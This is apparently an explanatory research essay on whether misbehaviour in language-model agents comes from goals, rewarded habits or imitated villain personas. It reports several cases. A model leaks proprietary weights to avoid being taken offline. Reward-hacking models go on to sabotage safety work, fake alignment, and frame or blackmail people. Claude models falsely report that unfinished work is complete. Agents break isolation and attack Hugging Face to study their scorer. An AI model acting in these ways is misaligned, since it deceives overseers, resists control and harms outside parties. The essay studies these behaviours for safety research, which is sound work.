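GPT-5 probably couldn't do the tasks it always failed, so those failures don't mean it was pursuing the wrong goal. It may also have failed in a different way each time, which a score of 0 wouldn't show. Hägele and colleagues scored individual tests within each task, which reveals more of that variation. A model can therefore look systematic or incoherent on similar work, depending on how much detail the score records.

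Success in real research also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The 46% average therefore combines some work that agents usually do well with some that they usually fail at.

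Models still do worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the proposals useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluation design has no agreed correct answers, so researchers could measure how much a model's proposals vary but would struggle to measure their bias.

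## Whether harmful behaviour in language-model agents comes from goals or from learned rules

If a language model's errors all favour the same outcome, an observer can't tell from that pattern alone what causes them. The model may be pursuing that outcome. It may have learned many separate habits that were each rewarded in training. Or it may be imitating a type of character from its training text, which includes many villains.

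### Four tests

Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing the model's situation or the model itself. Each explanation predicts different results:

| Test | The model pursues an outcome | The model follows rewarded habits | The model imitates a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | It looks for other routes, including new ones | It tries other routes that training rewarded, then stops | It does what the character would do |
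| Reword the situation | The behaviour survives if the model still understands the situation | The behaviour fades as the wording moves away from training | The behaviour survives if the new wording still brings out the character |
| Attach a cost | It pays up to what the outcome is worth | Only the kinds of cost that mattered in training make a difference | It pays if the character would |
| Alter one internal representation | It heads for a different outcome, as skilfully as before | One habit changes and the others stay | Many unrelated behaviours change together |

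Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure can reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. For example, a model that gives up when its route is blocked may be unable to find another. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by testing what a model can do on parts of a task, then measuring how fully it uses those abilities on the whole task. If a model can manage every step of a detour but never takes it, it probably isn't trying to reach the destination.

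An example from *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) illustrates the rewording test. The researchers gave a model the goal of avoiding ten minutes offline. It could send proprietary model weights to an unauthorized outsider or take a harmless action. The probability of the harmful choice averaged 0.84 over ten versions of the prompt. In 30 runs where the model picked its own answer, it chose the harmful action 24 times and carried it out each time.

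The behaviour may not have persisted under every rewording, since eight versions with a probability of 1 and two with a probability of 0.2 would also average 0.84. The prompt also supplied the goal and described the setting as a fictional sandbox, so the result is weak evidence of what the model would pursue unprompted.

Testing what an agent will give up to reach an outcome works best when researchers vary the size of the sacrifice, because a system that compares outcomes should refuse once the sacrifice is large enough. The cases below include only sacrifices that happened to arise. Altering an agent's internal representation can be a more precise test, as when researchers redirected the cheese-seeking maze agent by changing a single internal value.

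### Bad advice and the villain in the training text

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

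*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found such answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The models trained with and without this framing both learned to write insecure code, so that habit can't be the whole explanation.

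These experiments can't apply the tests of blocked routes and costs, because each question ends after one answer. The results on rewording are mixed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehave only when certain keywords or contexts appear. Mixing in good data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, hid the problem from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the harmful training data.

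The test of internal representations gives the clearest results. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many simpler features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see its effect.

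The feature with the largest effect normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The researchers limited the changes so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Playing a villain makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to play a villain and to behave like one in other ways.

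The feature was noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers at that level. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the data was bad health advice, or 75% was insecure code.

Other models show similar effects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, changed single features in four models with public parameters and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave a smaller model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions associated with recklessness.

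When Nadaf removed these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be why the behaviour didn't generalise. Nadaf's model also didn't reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the educational version in its answers. Fine-tuning on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version led to 4.5% to 8.0%.

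A single villainous character probably doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the strongest feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods, while a feature linked to sarcasm did increase falsehoods. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that internal activity from one fine-tuned model could only partially replace that of another. Even so, a few characters predict the misbehaviour much better than a long list of unrelated rules would.

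Emergent misalignment doesn't fit neatly into either category, goals or heuristics. The short description "answer as a villain would" predicts a lot of the model's behaviour, but it specifies a manner of behaving, not an outcome. The harm is systematic even though the model need not be trying to bring anything about. It can also look random, since a model that answers as a villain one time in five may score high on error-incoherence.

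Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misbehaviour from the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. This suggests that developers can easily correct such misbehaviour once they notice it. But it is weak evidence against a hidden goal, because the model had no opportunity to resist the correction.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reported that models which learned to reward hack on real training tasks began to misbehave elsewhere too. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to accept aims they didn't share.

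The researchers had told the models about possible ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through invented documents in the training data. One remedy was inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The models still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail. They combined ten measures of misbehaviour into a score from 0 to 1. Five models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

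Cheating earned the same reward with or without permission, so reward alone can't explain why it spread only when it wasn't permitted. Imitating a character can explain this, because someone who uses a permitted trick isn't a villain. But habits could explain it too if they depend on the prompt. A model might learn to cheat when the prompt allows it, then behave well in tests whose prompts don't mention cheating. This is plausible because Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting can hide misbehaviour that returns on prompts similar to those in training.

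Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny also tried to change its attitude to cheating by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than before, and all four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55. A model's stated attitude can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour after further training.

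The spread from cheating to other harmful behaviour is also less reliable than the cheating itself. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one scenario, the model works for a trading firm that will expand its use of AI if another human manager breaks the rules, and the model can invent a violation. After learning to cheat, two versions of the small model Olmo, trained with different random seeds, framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials.

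Framing the colleague would give the model more influence, which looks like a motive. But the same two versions misbehaved in only 4% and 10% of trials in another scenario, where the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. A general drive for influence should have led to misbehaviour in both scenarios, unless the model found the blackmail harder to work out.

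Some models learn to cheat without developing the wider misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks that allowed cheating, without telling them about any tricks. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. They also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. But their scores on the six misbehaviour tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi also sometimes failed before this training.

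How the models responded when a trick failed is more informative. On tasks like those in training, they tried one trick after another until something worked, but on unfamiliar tasks they often tried only the first trick they thought of. In one maze task, a model could have searched the computer for the file that defined its reward. It rarely did, but when it did, it exploited the file successfully.

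Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, not a general drive for reward. Among these cases, this is the best evidence for a bundle of rewarded habits. The habits lost much of their effectiveness in new conditions, as the case for heuristic policies predicts. But the result has other possible explanations. A small penalty for long answers in training may have discouraged searching, almost all the training tasks involved software, and longer training might have produced a more general drive.

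Partway through training, the researchers also began telling the models that cheating was evil and forbidden. Rewards fell briefly, then recovered as the models resumed cheating, apparently without ever mentioning the instruction. Training was still rewarding the cheating, so a habit would have persisted despite the new wording, as a goal might.

### Unfinished work that looks finished

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, described a subtler kind of cheating in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He drew mostly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. The models often skipped parts of the work, played down problems and reported success.

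In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most of the program's functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model described the old functions as a way to keep the program compatible. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

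Greenblatt tried to keep the model from finishing early, but each attempt blocked only one way of doing so. Instructions to be thorough often had no effect. A checklist helped, but the model skipped steps, left problems for "future work" or cited time limits that didn't exist. Greenblatt then required the model to declare the checklist complete before stopping, and it sometimes did so falsely.

A planner determined to stop early might behave this way. But training could also have rewarded each excuse separately, wherever graders couldn't easily check the work. The model readily admitted the truth when asked, which suggests that it wasn't following a consistent plan to deceive. Greenblatt thinks that the models seek apparent success, but that a patchwork of motivations produces most of this behaviour. Some of it may be plain inability, and Greenblatt couldn't always tell the difference.

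Greenblatt acknowledges that this way of using the models is atypical, which makes it a kind of distribution shift. The models' skill at making work look complete seems to have held up better than their skill at completing it. If a patchwork of habits is responsible, it lost competence at the intended task without losing the competence that misled people.

This account is not based on controlled measurements, only on Greenblatt's estimate that Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on certain kinds of task. The problem may also be temporary. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that there would be much less of it in comparable use within a year, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear, but expected similar behaviour to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

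### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

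METR used AI to analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in how the test's automated scorer worked, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many had several motives. The main one was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

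The agents acted coherently. They divided up the work, and one coordinated hundreds of others. An agent running out of its allotted budget passed its notes to a successor that had more left. From July 9 until the attack began on July 11, the group worked mostly on several ways to make cheated results look legitimate. When a more promising route through Hugging Face appeared, hundreds switched to it. Over 90% of the agents already established in the group took part.

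The group also made many mistakes. Agents set off false alarms, made confident but wrong predictions, and crashed their own systems. These errors didn't stop the group because other agents could carry on when one failed. Its biggest mistake was believing that the scorer would check how the agents had obtained their answers. They attacked another company's systems partly because of this belief, although they had already worked out answers that would have passed.

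Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others information. Many of them believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. One agent, at least in its written reasoning, decided by comparing outcomes. It put the likely benefit of its experiment at under 5% and thought the risk of failure might exceed 20%, so it called the experiment off. Another had a large budget left but gave in to pressure from the group and agreed to sacrifice its run.

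An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to take these risks. Some agents may have had the group's success as a goal. They may also have learned to cooperate or to follow a coordinator's orders, without comparing how different actions would turn out for anyone.

The agents also set limits inconsistently. They often recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. Few agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

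An agent pursuing only the scorer would not have ruled out a polite email while allowing a break-in, but a learned rule against manipulating people could explain that choice. The episode therefore looks like the mixture of rules and planning described earlier, though it involved far more planning than the hospital robot needed.

METR couldn't apply the other two tests. It had no access to the main model involved, so it couldn't reword the situation for that model or examine its internal representations. It also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail, and its remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has said agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Some of the cooperation may therefore have been a habit that training had already rewarded rather than a plan the agents devised in July.

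### What training could have selected for

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, helps explain why these cases are hard to classify. It treats a trained system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are parts of its processing that influence its behaviour. Training tends to keep the patterns whose actions cause training to keep them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, describes three kinds of pattern that training could keep for this reason.

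A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or something closely connected with selection, such as reward. A schemer wants to be selected only as a means to power. A kludge has a mix of motivations tuned to the training tasks, such as wanting to tell users what they like to hear. If cheating earns the most reward, all three will cheat in training, and for a while their behaviour may be identical.

A kludge, a reward-seeker and a schemer would behave differently after deployment. Suppose a company gives a coding model a task with no automated tests. A kludge that learned to interfere with tests would have none to interfere with. A reward-seeker might look for another way to influence its rating, and a schemer might use the opportunity to weaken the company's oversight. The follow-up post argues that a kludge is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently. This claim is close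 to the first premise of the argument for heuristic policies, and it fits well with the behaviour of the models that gave up after one failed trick.

The July agents are a harder case for that prediction. Breaking into another company to study a scorer seems unprecedented, but the test required agents to find weaknesses in software. A kludge could combine a strong general skill at hacking with a habit of looking for information about the scorer, and the two could produce a novel attack without a single motivation guiding all of it.

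Selection by reward also can't by itself explain some of the other experiments' findings, such as why permission to cheat changes a model's other behaviour even though the reward is the same. The associations a model brings from its earlier training text also seem to matter. The follow-up post says that this account also omits the effect of reflection and deliberation on a system's motivations, and suggests that this might even be the main influence. It also predicts that AI systems will change one another's motivations as they communicate more. The July message board may have been an early example, because some agents treated others' attacks as a reason to join in.

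Emergent misalignment and the toolkit of tricks are the most direct evidence on whether systematic harm needs a goal. Researchers can explain much of the misbehaviour in both cases without assuming a goal, although the damage was limited to bad answers and cheated tests. The overselling, the July attack and the wider misbehaviour that followed cheating could each have come from more than one of the proposed sources.

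Researchers could narrow down the explanations for the July attack by rerunning the test in a sealed environment and telling some agents, truthfully, that the scorer accepts any correct answer, however they found it. An agent that wanted only a high score would submit its answer and stop. One that wanted to help the group would tell the other agents first. An agent with a habit of joining shared projects might keep working on the attack even after no one needed it.
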